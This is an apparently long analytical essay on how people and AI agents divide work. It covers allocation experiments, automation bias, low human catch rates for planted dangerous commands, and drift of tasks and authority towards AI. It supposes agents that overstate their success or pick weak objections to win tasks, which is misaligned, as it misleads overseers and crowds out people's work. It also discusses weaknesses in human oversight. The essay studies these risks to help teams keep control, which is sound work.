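*Effective Task Allocation in Ad Hoc Human-Agent Teams* (Abuhaimed and Sen, 2022) tested an agent that had to discover its partner's skills, whereas the Lego robot began with measured times for everyone. The researchers recruited 130 people online and paired each with an agent. In half the pairs the person divided the work, and in the other half the agent did. Each pair played four rounds of 32 short tasks: identifying a language, finding a word in a grid of letters, naming a landmark's country and dating a famous event. Each partner had to do half the tasks.

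When the agent was in charge, the person first stated their confidence in each type of task. In round one, the agent split every type evenly, at random, to see how the person did. In later rounds it gave two types to the person and kept two, choosing the division with the highest expected success. After each round, it revised its estimate of the person's success rate for each type:

$$\text{new estimate} = 0.6 \times \text{old estimate} + 0.4 \times \text{latest success rate}.$$

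The starting estimates needed revising. The table's first two columns of percentages show the averages that Abuhaimed and Sen found for people, and the last column is for an invented agent.

| Type of task | Person's stated confidence | Person's actual success | Invented agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 63 | 78 | 60 |
| Landmarks | 57 | 76 | 60 |
| Word grids | 78 | 95 | 85 |
| Events | 41 | 37 | 35 |

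People underestimated themselves on the three more familiar types and slightly overestimated themselves on events. If the invented agent believes their estimates, it gives the person events and languages, where the person's stated lead over the agent is largest, and the pair succeeds on 65% of tasks. After one round of typical results, the estimates for the person become 69, 65, 85 and 39. The person's largest leads are then in languages and landmarks, and dividing the work that way raises the pair's success rate to 68.5%.

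The real agent also improved quickly. These are the percentages of tasks that the pairs completed successfully.

| Who divided the work | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 66 | 67 | 71 | 71 | 69 |
| Agent | 59 | 76 | 82 | 83 | 75 |

Splitting the tasks at random put the agent seven points behind in round one, but the agent made up the loss by the end of round two. A pair that would work together only once would have done better letting the person decide.

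The learning rule has a weakness that four rounds are too few to reveal. The agent revises its estimate only for types it gives to the person. If the person does badly on landmarks in the first round, the agent may take over landmarks and never get evidence that its estimate was wrong. In a team that stays together for a year, one bad week could determine someone's role. Giving each member an occasional trial task would reduce this risk.

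Performance and enjoyment both improved in this experiment when the agent divided the work. People succeeded on 87% of their own tasks when the agent chose them and 81% when they chose for themselves, and the agent gave them more of the types they liked. The agent's own success rate was 74% when it allocated the tasks and 59% when people did. People had seen the agent's exact chance of success for each type of task, so a lack of information about the agent can't explain why they used it badly. Abuhaimed and Sen leave the cause open. People's mistakes about their own skills may be part of it, since a good division depends on both partners' chances of success.

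But a program decided each of the agent's results by tossing a weighted coin, instead of having the agent answer questions. The agent knew its exact chances of success, whereas language models tend to overestimate theirs.

Because each partner had to do half the work, the experiment also could not show the harm that overconfidence can do. Suppose the invented agent overstates its chance of success by 12 points on every type of task. If it must take exactly two types, the division stays the same, because it gains the same 12 points whichever types it takes. Without that rule, each type goes to the partner with the higher chance, judged by the agent's claims and the person's actual success rates. An honest agent would then get no tasks, and the person would succeed on 71.5% of them. The overconfident agent claims 97% for word grids and 47% for events, gets both, and lowers the pair's success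 rate to 68.5%. The real agent could not have obtained more work whatever it claimed, so the experiment did not test an agent that bargains for a larger share.

In *Team Performance and User Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Agent Teams*, Abuhaimed and Sen (2024) extended the experiment. In teams of one person and two agents, the success rate was 82% when an agent allocated the tasks and 71% when the person did. People were also more satisfied with the result when an agent did the allocating (4.22 compared with 3.90 on a five-point scale), and about equally satisfied with the process either way.

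In pairs, however, people liked the process better when they allocated the work themselves (3.87 compared with 3.54). Abuhaimed and Sen told some participants that their partner was human, although it was the same agent. These people also preferred to allocate the work themselves (4.03 compared with 3.60). Participants seem to have objected to losing the decision, whether they thought they had lost it to a person or a machine.

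The agent's advantage in these pairs was only about three percentage points, half of what it had been in 2022 on the same tasks. A team with different work therefore can't count on any particular gain.

The preference for deciding did not appear in the Lego experiment, where people were glad to let the robot decide. The difficulty of planning may explain the difference. Dividing four types of task between two partners is easy, whereas assigning 16 jobs to three workers with different speeds is hard. People may value the authority to allocate tasks more when it is easy to use, though none of these experiments tested this by varying the difficulty. If they do, an agent that drafts a plan and lets the person change it could remove most of the planning work while leaving the decision to the person.

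### Machines that pass on the hard cases

A machine can decide case by case whether to do the work itself or pass it to a person, rather than planning a whole round of work. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019, published in a journal in 2022). In their first study, 449 people and an image-recognition program labelled 100 photographs, choosing from ten labels for each.

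| Arrangement | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| People, who could pass images to the AI | 74% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| AI, which could pass images to people | 87% |

The AI passed an image to the person whenever its estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average success rate of people working alone. If every image had gone to whichever of the two would get it right, accuracy would have been about 90%. The rule achieved roughly three quarters of that possible improvement over the AI alone. Only three of the 146 pairs of AI and person did worse than the AI by itself.

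The rule depends on the AI's estimates being accurate. This program's average estimate of its chance of being right was 76.9%, and it labelled 77 of the 100 images correctly. An overconfident coding agent would keep work that it should hand over.

People delegated badly mainly because they couldn't tell which images were beyond them. Among the images that most people found hard, they were no more likely to give the AI the hardest ones. In a second study with 453 people, Fügener and colleagues advised some participants to label an image only if they felt certain. For others, they enforced this rule by automatically sending the AI any image the person wasn't certain about. Enforcing the rule raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points compared with a group that had no rule, but only to about the level of the AI alone.

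People's confidence was somewhat informative, since they were right 87% of the time when they felt certain and 43% of the time when they felt least certain. But this was not enough for the human-AI pair to clearly beat the AI alone. If programmers are no better than these participants at recognising which tasks are too hard, the right to reject an agent's proposals will add less than it seems to.

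People in the condition that produced the 87% result labelled all 100 images, and the researchers combined their answers with the AI's afterwards. No participant labelled only the images that were too hard for the AI, so the result doesn't account for the possibility that this might be more tiring or discouraging than labelling a normal mixture.

In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues found that their 196 participants performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew it had done so. The researchers trace both effects to *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can do the task. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of cases, because people who are given cases that suit them will succeed more often and feel more capable without having become more skilled.

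In *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Fügener and colleagues make an exception to delegation by machines for critical medical decisions, and perhaps legal ones. They say culture and ethics require a human to make these decisions, with AI only supporting that person.

### Language models as managers

None of the allocators described so far was a language model. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) put language-model agents into real teamwork, where they could edit text, select images and message their human partners. But it studied how much work people delegate to agents, not what happens when agents assign work to people.

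In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, 21 language models acted as managers and assigned projects, but nobody carried the projects out. The models' figures for accuracy and enjoyment were as dependable as the Lego robot's times, so the experiment tested only what the models valued.

The models' choices depended heavily on how important the project was. When the stakes were high, about 6 points of enjoyment made up for one point of accuracy for people, but 11 of the 21 models required more than 20. If the human was 10 percentage points less accurate than the AI, those models would require over 200 points of enjoyment on a scale that ends at 100, so they would assign the project to the AI however much the human enjoyed it. When the stakes were low, 17 of the models gave enjoyment more weight than people did.

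The models also differed, even when they came from the same company. People cared more about sparing a worker an unpleasant project than about giving them a pleasant one. Twelve of the models tended to have the same priority, and six tended to have the opposite one. A firm that replaces one model with another could therefore change how it treats its staff without anyone deciding to.

Because the models respond so strongly to stakes, whoever describes the tasks also partly decides who gets them. If a coding agent writes the description of the login page and labels it high-stakes, a language model acting as manager would probably give the page to whichever worker it expects to be more accurate. If that is the agent, the programmer loses the chance to learn the framework, even though the agent never asked for the task.

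## How people respond when an AI proposes the division of work

Under "agent proposes", a person makes the final decision about who does what, but this protects the team only if that person notices bad proposals. Suppose a coding agent proposes how to divide the week's twelve tasks and assigns itself a repair to the payroll code, which it has already broken twice. The programmer, busy with something else, sees that the first few lines of the proposal look sensible and approves it.

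*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it enough, including when it is wrong. Few researchers have studied this bias when an AI proposes who does what. Zhu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, but only a small subset of them tested a structured handover of the authority to decide. Most of the useful evidence comes from studies of similar choices, such as whether to approve an agent's command or trust its plan.

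### Why people follow bad proposals

Reviewing a proposal competes for attention with whatever else the person is doing. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of studies, found that people monitored automation poorly when manual tasks also needed their attention. This happened to both experts and novices, and practice alone did not prevent it. Coding agents add to the load because they produce so much to review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use them, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code.

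A proposal also acts as a default, because approving it takes one keystroke while rejecting it means working out a better division. Participants in the Lego experiment needed more than five minutes to plan 16 jobs, so a busy person may settle for a proposal that sounds right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, with 12 people in each. People who mistook a wrong answer for a right one often pointed to the agent's "reasonable" process.

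When an AI's proposals are usually right, people have a sound reason to check them less. Suppose that one proposal in 20 is wrong, that reading a proposal takes three minutes, and that a wrong one wastes 40. Even a reader who caught every error would save an average of only 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes per proposal, less than the reading takes, so it makes sense to approve without reading. If a wrong proposal wasted ten hours, reading would save an average of 30 minutes. People who get used to approving proposals without reading them when errors waste little time may keep doing so when errors would waste hours.

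People keep more control when they expect to be held responsible for the result. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less autonomy from AI in work they were responsible for. Responsibility is less clear when an agent proposes the division, one colleague approves it and another reviews the finished code. Each colleague may assume that someone else has considered whether the agent should have had the task.

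Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish two errors. In an error of *commission*, a person follows a system's wrong suggestion. In an error of *omission*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Both happened in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study. One participant believed a log that listed three items as added to a food order, although the browser showed only two. Several others asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site and got a wrong list, usually because the agent had never scrolled to the appetizer section.

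The right to reject a proposal helps people block bad assignments but does little about tasks the agent leaves out. If the agent's list doesn't include telling customers about an outage, the programmer has nothing to reject. A team can reduce this risk by writing its own checklist, including any tasks reserved for people, before the agent proposes anything.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

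Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so these figures alone don't show that users were careless.

A more telling figure is the *catch rate*, the share of wrong proposals that a person rejects. Let $w$ be the share of proposals that are wrong, $h$ the catch rate, and $f$ the share of good proposals that the person also rejects. The overall rejection rate is

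$$r = wh + (1-w)f.$$

If 5% of requests are wrong and users reject 3% of all requests, they could be catching anywhere from none of the wrong requests (if they reject only good ones) to 60% of them (if they reject only wrong ones).

To measure how often people catch dangerous permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% refused when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

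The table illustrates what such rates would mean for 100 proposals, five of them wrong. The last three rows assume that the person approves every good proposal.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals rejected | Wrong proposals approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the five wrong ones | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Rejects five at random | 0.25 | 4.75 | 95% |
| Catches 17%, like testers early on | 0.85 | 4.15 | 99.2% |
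| Catches 13.6%, like testers overall | 0.68 | 4.32 | 99.3% |
| Catches 5%, like testers after 50 requests | 0.25 | 4.75 | 99.8% |

The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, but the first catches 20 times as many wrong proposals. At the testers' overall rate, more than four of the five wrong proposals go ahead.

Real teams may do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment where a deleted database would have done them no harm. A programmer might look harder at a command that could destroy their own work. Real teams may also do worse, because the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, and because a bad division of tasks rarely looks as alarming as a dangerous command. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, since each tester saw only one planted command, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click.

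Anthropic used these results to justify making "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a program reviews commands in place of the user. The program blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that it would have let through the other 11%. In its earlier post, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. A low figure for human review helps Anthropic's case for the change, so it would be worth having somebody else repeat the study.

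### How people judge whole plans

A plan submitted for approval is closer to a proposed division of work than a single command is. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so people evidently do push back when they have something substantial to read. This fits Wu and colleagues' survey, in which only 34% of developers gave agents a lot of autonomy in planning, compared with 53% in testing.

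Anthropic does not report how many of the plans were wrong, so the 39% rejection rate does not measure how often users caught a wrong plan. If 5% of the plans were wrong, users must have rejected at least 36% of the good ones. If 39% were wrong, users could have caught all of them, or they could have rejected plans at random. Some users may have rejected a sound plan because they had thought of something to add.

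*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closest to measuring how often people catch flawed plans. In the study, 248 people received an agent's plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Three plans were good and three had flaws. About half of the participants could not edit the plans and just said whether they trusted each one to produce the right outcome. They distrusted the flawed plans 3% to 21% of the time, depending on the task and on whether they would help carry out the plan. They trusted the good plans 81% to 97% of the time.

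Averaged over the tasks, these participants distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the good ones, so they were no more likely to distrust a plan when it was flawed. He and colleagues counted a plan as flawed if it missed any necessary detail, which makes this result less damning. The flawed plan for the credit card task still worked about three quarters of the time, so people who trusted it were often right. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. A newer model would write better plans, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

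People who are careful in one part of their work may not be careful in another. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

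Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers were volunteers reporting their own habits, and hearing about these problems probably does not make people careless. Still, teams have little reason to expect warnings alone to improve reviews.

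A team can't rely on reviewers to know when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign of failure. People who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

### When people reject good proposals

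In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called relying on automation too much *misuse* and relying on it too little *disuse*. A programmer who approves an agent's bad proposal loses time, and so does one who refuses to let an agent upgrade a library and then spends two days on a job it would have done well in an hour.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people decide whether to rely on an AI. They had 240 people check grammar, plan day trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten items of each kind. For each item, people either answered themselves or let an AI answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. After every item, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer.

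People handed over more items when they believed the AI was accurate, and fewer when they were confident in themselves. Their beliefs about the AI also carried over between unrelated tasks. For every 10 points higher they rated it at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. A programmer could turn down an agent's offer to write tests because it once handled a customer badly.

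Participants also changed their minds slowly. Suppose a programmer thinks that an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on nine past tasks. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, one failure should lower the estimate by

$$\frac{80}{9+1} = 8 \text{ points},$$

to 72%. Participants moved only about half as far as the rule recommends, which in this case would leave the estimate at 76%. This slowness can cause either error, since people go on trusting an agent that has become worse and distrusting one that has improved.

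Distrust may also be harder to correct in a real team than in Biswas and colleagues' study, where participants saw the AI's answer even when they had chosen to answer themselves. A programmer who turns down every offer never finds out how the agent would have done, and may be judging it by a version that its maker replaced months ago.

People can also make a good proposal worse by changing it. The other half of He and colleagues' participants could edit the agent's plans. The three good plans scored 5 out of 5 before editing and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 afterwards. For a plan to set some alarms, editing lowered the success rate from about 92% to 78%. Editing did help with a currency exchange, in which the agent had combined two transactions into one step. It raised that plan's success rate from zero to about one in nine.

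People often have good reasons to turn down an agent's offer, though. Wu and colleagues asked developers when they chose to work without an agent. The most common answers were that they would be faster alone or find the task easier (59%), that they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill (51%), and that guiding the agent would take more effort than doing the work (38%). In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks from work and daily life, and found that people who worried that automating a task would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation.

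Wheeler and colleagues also cite an audit of 844 work tasks. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. I would not call this disuse without knowing more, because the experts were judging what the technology required and the workers may have cared about other things. A refusal is a mistake only if the person would have got more of what they wanted by accepting. The programmer who keeps the library upgrade because of old distrust gets nothing in return for the lost speed, but the one who keeps the login page to learn a framework gains a skill.

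### Better ways to present a proposal

One remedy is for the person to divide the work before seeing the agent's proposal. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews evidence on asking people to commit to a judgement first. Such methods reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three methods of making people think harder failed, particularly among those who don't much enjoy demanding thought.

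Dividing all twelve tasks first would also use up much of the time that a proposal saves. More quickly, the programmer could mark only the tasks they want to keep and those they wouldn't trust to the agent, then see where the proposal differs. This would direct their attention to the disagreements, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake that both had made.

The agent could also offer two or three divisions of the work and give reasons against the one it prefers. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an earlier finding that people relied less on AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. People found the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome, so a team might use them only for its riskier tasks.

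Explanations sometimes make people more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. An agent should therefore give reasons for its proposal that the programmer can check in seconds. The programmer can compare "two of my last three payroll repairs failed" with a record, but cannot easily check "this repair suits my strengths". An agent that gains from winning the task could still choose weak objections to its own proposal, and AI can be very persuasive. It is safer to take the objections from the record or from a second agent with nothing to gain.

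It may also help to show the assumptions behind a proposal. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, people found the most errors with a summary of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. The researchers then built a display that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 people in each study, the researchers could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The extra confidence is a reason to test any new display on known errors before relying on it.

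A team could also ask people to make fewer decisions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that an agent that refers 500 actions a day to a tired reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

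The testers' catch rates suggest that fewer decisions would help only a little. Suppose a person reviews 100 proposals with five wrong ones spread evenly among them, and catches 17% of the wrong ones in the first half and 5% in the second. On average they catch

$$2.5 \times 0.17 + 2.5 \times 0.05 = 0.55.$$

Suppose a filter passes on only 20 proposals, including four of the five wrong ones. If people catch 17% of the wrong proposals they see, they will catch 0.68 on average, and more than four will go ahead. People may catch more mistakes when they approve a whole plan, if they read it more closely than a single command. But they can also miss a bad assignment when one approval covers twelve tasks, so the agent should list separately any task where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

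Finally, a team can plant a few wrong proposals to find out how many its reviewers catch. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans. The software has to withdraw a planted proposal as soon as somebody approves it. Testing each reviewer separately would be worthwhile, since they probably differ a good deal. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, compared with 2% for differences between activities.

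The results take time to become useful. Someone who catches three of 20 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, and planting 20 errors at one a week takes almost five months. More frequent tests would give an answer sooner, but they would take more of the reviewer's time and might make people suspicious of good proposals. It is also unclear whether planted errors make people more careful with real ones. Anthropic's study can't show this, because each tester saw only one planted error.

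## Whether repeated negotiation moves work and authority to the AI

When a programmer and an agent divide twelve tasks this week, their choices affect how they divide next week's list. Whoever repairs the payroll code will know it better and can point to the result. After a year, the agent might be doing nearly all the tasks, though nobody chose that outcome. *Drift* is a lasting shift of tasks, or of the authority to allocate them, towards the AI without anyone deciding that the shift should happen.

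### Three shifts to keep apart

The most visible shift is that the agent does more of the tasks. It may also gain the authority to decide who does which task, for example because the programmer stops reading its proposals. People may also become less able to take back the tasks or the authority.

| Shift | Example | A way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does more tasks | The agent's share rises from five of twelve tasks to ten | Share of tasks or hours |
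| The AI holds more allocation authority | The agent starts repairs without proposing them first | Share of allocation decisions that a person made or changed |
| People can take less back | The programmer can no longer repair payroll code alone | Time a person needs to do the task without the agent |

Coding agents already do much of the work while people do most of the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. A classifier sorted the decisions in each session into planning, such as choosing an approach or judging when the job was finished, and execution, such as picking the files to edit. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Planning covers more than deciding who does which task, and an average over seven months can't show whether people's share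 was falling.

The agent took about 12 actions per instruction when the user seemed to be an expert at the task, and about 5 when the user seemed to be a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A large share of work for the agent is therefore weak evidence that its user has lost control, because the user may know exactly what to ask for.

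The ability to take work back is the hardest of these to observe. If two programmers both leave every payroll repair to the agent, their weekly task lists will look the same until the agent fails, even if one could resume the work tomorrow and the other would need three months to relearn the code.

### How one award leads to the next

Suppose the programmer and the agent would each succeed at 70% of repairs to failing tests. The agent gets most of the early repairs because it bids within seconds. It soon has 14 successes in 20 attempts, while the programmer has two in three. These success rates are almost equal, but the longer record is stronger evidence. By a standard calculation, the agent's true rate is unlikely to be below 48%, while the programmer's could plausibly be as low as 21%. A cautious manager therefore picks the agent, which makes the agent's record even longer.

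Meanwhile, the programmer gets less practice, so their next honest bid is worse. Skills can disappear even before the agent wins any tasks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. A firm might cancel its payroll training because it expects next year's agent to do the work. If that agent turns out to be mediocre, it may still get the work because nobody else has learned to do it.

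Each task the agent wins also takes time from the programmer it bids against, who has to check the work. If checking takes 15 minutes per task, 80 tasks take 20 hours, half of the programmer's week. Adding checking time to each bid accounts for those minutes, but not for the tasks that the programmer is now too busy to bid for. If the agent wins 20 of those tasks, checking grows to 25 hours. If the bids leave out checking time, the agent wins even more tasks.

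Whoever splits a job into tasks influences who gets them before anyone bids. An agent could split a new login page into eleven small coding tasks and one decision about what happens when customers forget their passwords, and it would probably win the coding tasks. A person might instead combine that decision with the code that depends on it, which would give a human programmer a better chance at much of the job. In Anthropic's data, Claude took about 16 actions per instruction when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about 8 when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. This doesn't prove that planning brought Claude more work, since people may leave the planning to it on long, routine jobs.

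### A model of lock-in

Practice alone can turn a small early lead into a nearly permanent one, which is called *lock-in*. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate this. The agent's skill stays at 0.5, and the person's skill is $h$, between 0 and 1. The agent's share of the tasks is

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(0.5-h)}}.$$

Equally skilled partners get half the tasks each, and $k$ sets how sharply the awards react to a difference in skill. If the person's skill is 0.4, the agent gets 55% of the tasks when $k$ is 2 and 69% when $k$ is 8. After each round, the person's skill changes by

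$$g(1-s-h),$$

where $1-s$ is the person's share of the tasks and $g$ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Skill therefore moves towards the person's share. Somebody who does 80% of the tasks heads towards a skill of 0.8, and somebody who does 10% heads towards 0.1. The table shows the agent's share when $g$ is 0.2.

| Person's starting skill | $k$ | At the start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the end |
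|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 2 | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.48 | 8 | 54% | 72% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.52 | 8 | 46% | 28% | 5% | 2% |

When $k$ is 2, a person whose skill starts at 0.48 gets 49% of the tasks. This share is slightly higher than their skill, so their skill rises and the gap closes. When $k$ is 8, the same person gets 46%, so their skill falls and their next share is smaller. The tipping point is $k = 4$, because a small gap in skill moves the person's share away from half by about $k/4$ times the gap.

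When small differences strongly affect who is awarded a task, a team can therefore get locked into giving nearly all the work to either the person or the AI. A person who starts at 0.52 ends up doing 98% of the work. Something similar could happen in a real team if a manager gave up on an agent after one early failure and never noticed that later versions were better.

In the model, giving each task to whoever is better at the time can still leave the team relying on the worse worker. The agent starts ahead of the person whose skill is 0.48, but the person can learn and the agent can't. If skill is the chance of completing a task, the team that ends up relying on the agent completes about 49% of its tasks, while the team that ends up relying on the person completes about 97%. Relying on the person could be the mistake if the agent were improving quickly and the person had little left to learn.

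Nobody has measured $k$ for a team of people and agents. An auction that gives every task to the lowest bidder behaves as if $k$ were very high when all the tasks are alike. When the tasks vary a lot, the effective $k$ is lower, because a slight change in someone's overall skill changes who wins only a few of them.

### What people have handed over to coding agents

People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

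Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but more interruptions don't prove that people supervise more in total. A new user who dislikes a step can refuse permission for it, while a user who has turned off permission requests has to interrupt. The increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% could partly be objections that users would earlier have made by refusing permission.

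The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may reflect people discovering a setting they would have chosen on their first day.

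In some of the interruptions, users took work back from the agent. In about 7%, the user had received enough help to continue independently, and in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step personally. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less because the agent fails less is reasonable.

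Permission settings can last much longer than the task that prompted them, so a programmer who loosens them to finish one urgent job may give up the same decision in every later job. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

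Anthropic then made auto mode, in which a program reviews commands, the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In October, it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. Users who had chosen a different setting kept it, but those who never open the settings stopped approving actions themselves without having decided to. The loss of protection may be small, because human testers had caught so few dangerous commands.

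Auto mode can add checks for people who had already given the agent free rein. While it is on, it suspends the broadest rules that let commands run unchecked, and the program checks those commands instead. These settings control which actions an agent may take and don't directly determine who gets which task. They affect allocation mainly when they let an agent assign itself the repair of a fault it has noticed.

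Companies' figures for their own work mostly measure tasks done. News reports about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the share of the company's code that Claude writes at 80% (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*) or over 90% (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*), but neither figure shows who chose what to build.

Anthropic also tested something more directly related to authority, whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Better choices are a reason to give an agent more say, but the test did not record how often researchers let Claude decide.

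Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 participants how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Only 15% of the answers were "the entire amount", and 16% were "none". The table shows six of the nine areas of life in the survey.

| Area | Average (0 = none, 4 = all) | Wanted AI to do the entire task |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
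| Work | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 10.0% |

After controlling for trust and other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more, by 0.16 points on this scale. This fits the idea that handing work to AI once encourages people to do it again, but the difference is small, and people who were keen on AI may have tried it sooner.

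Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that many people want an AI to do the work while they keep the final say. One participant wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". But only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or another form of control. Perhaps the others assumed they would have it. A designer who asks people only how much work they want to hand over may never learn what authority they expect to keep.

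### Whether people keep a skill they share with AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish clinics introduced a program that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it in only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced the program with those done without it in the three months after. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises the results.

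The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the program was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas or cancers in about 39 more of the later patients.

Zhou warns that the patients in the two periods differed, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. But the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised the detection rate slightly, which makes the decline more convincing. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may have mostly missed less dangerous growths.

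*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after using it. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used a similar program. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

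| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. Individually, six doctors found fewer polyps, five found more and two stayed about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

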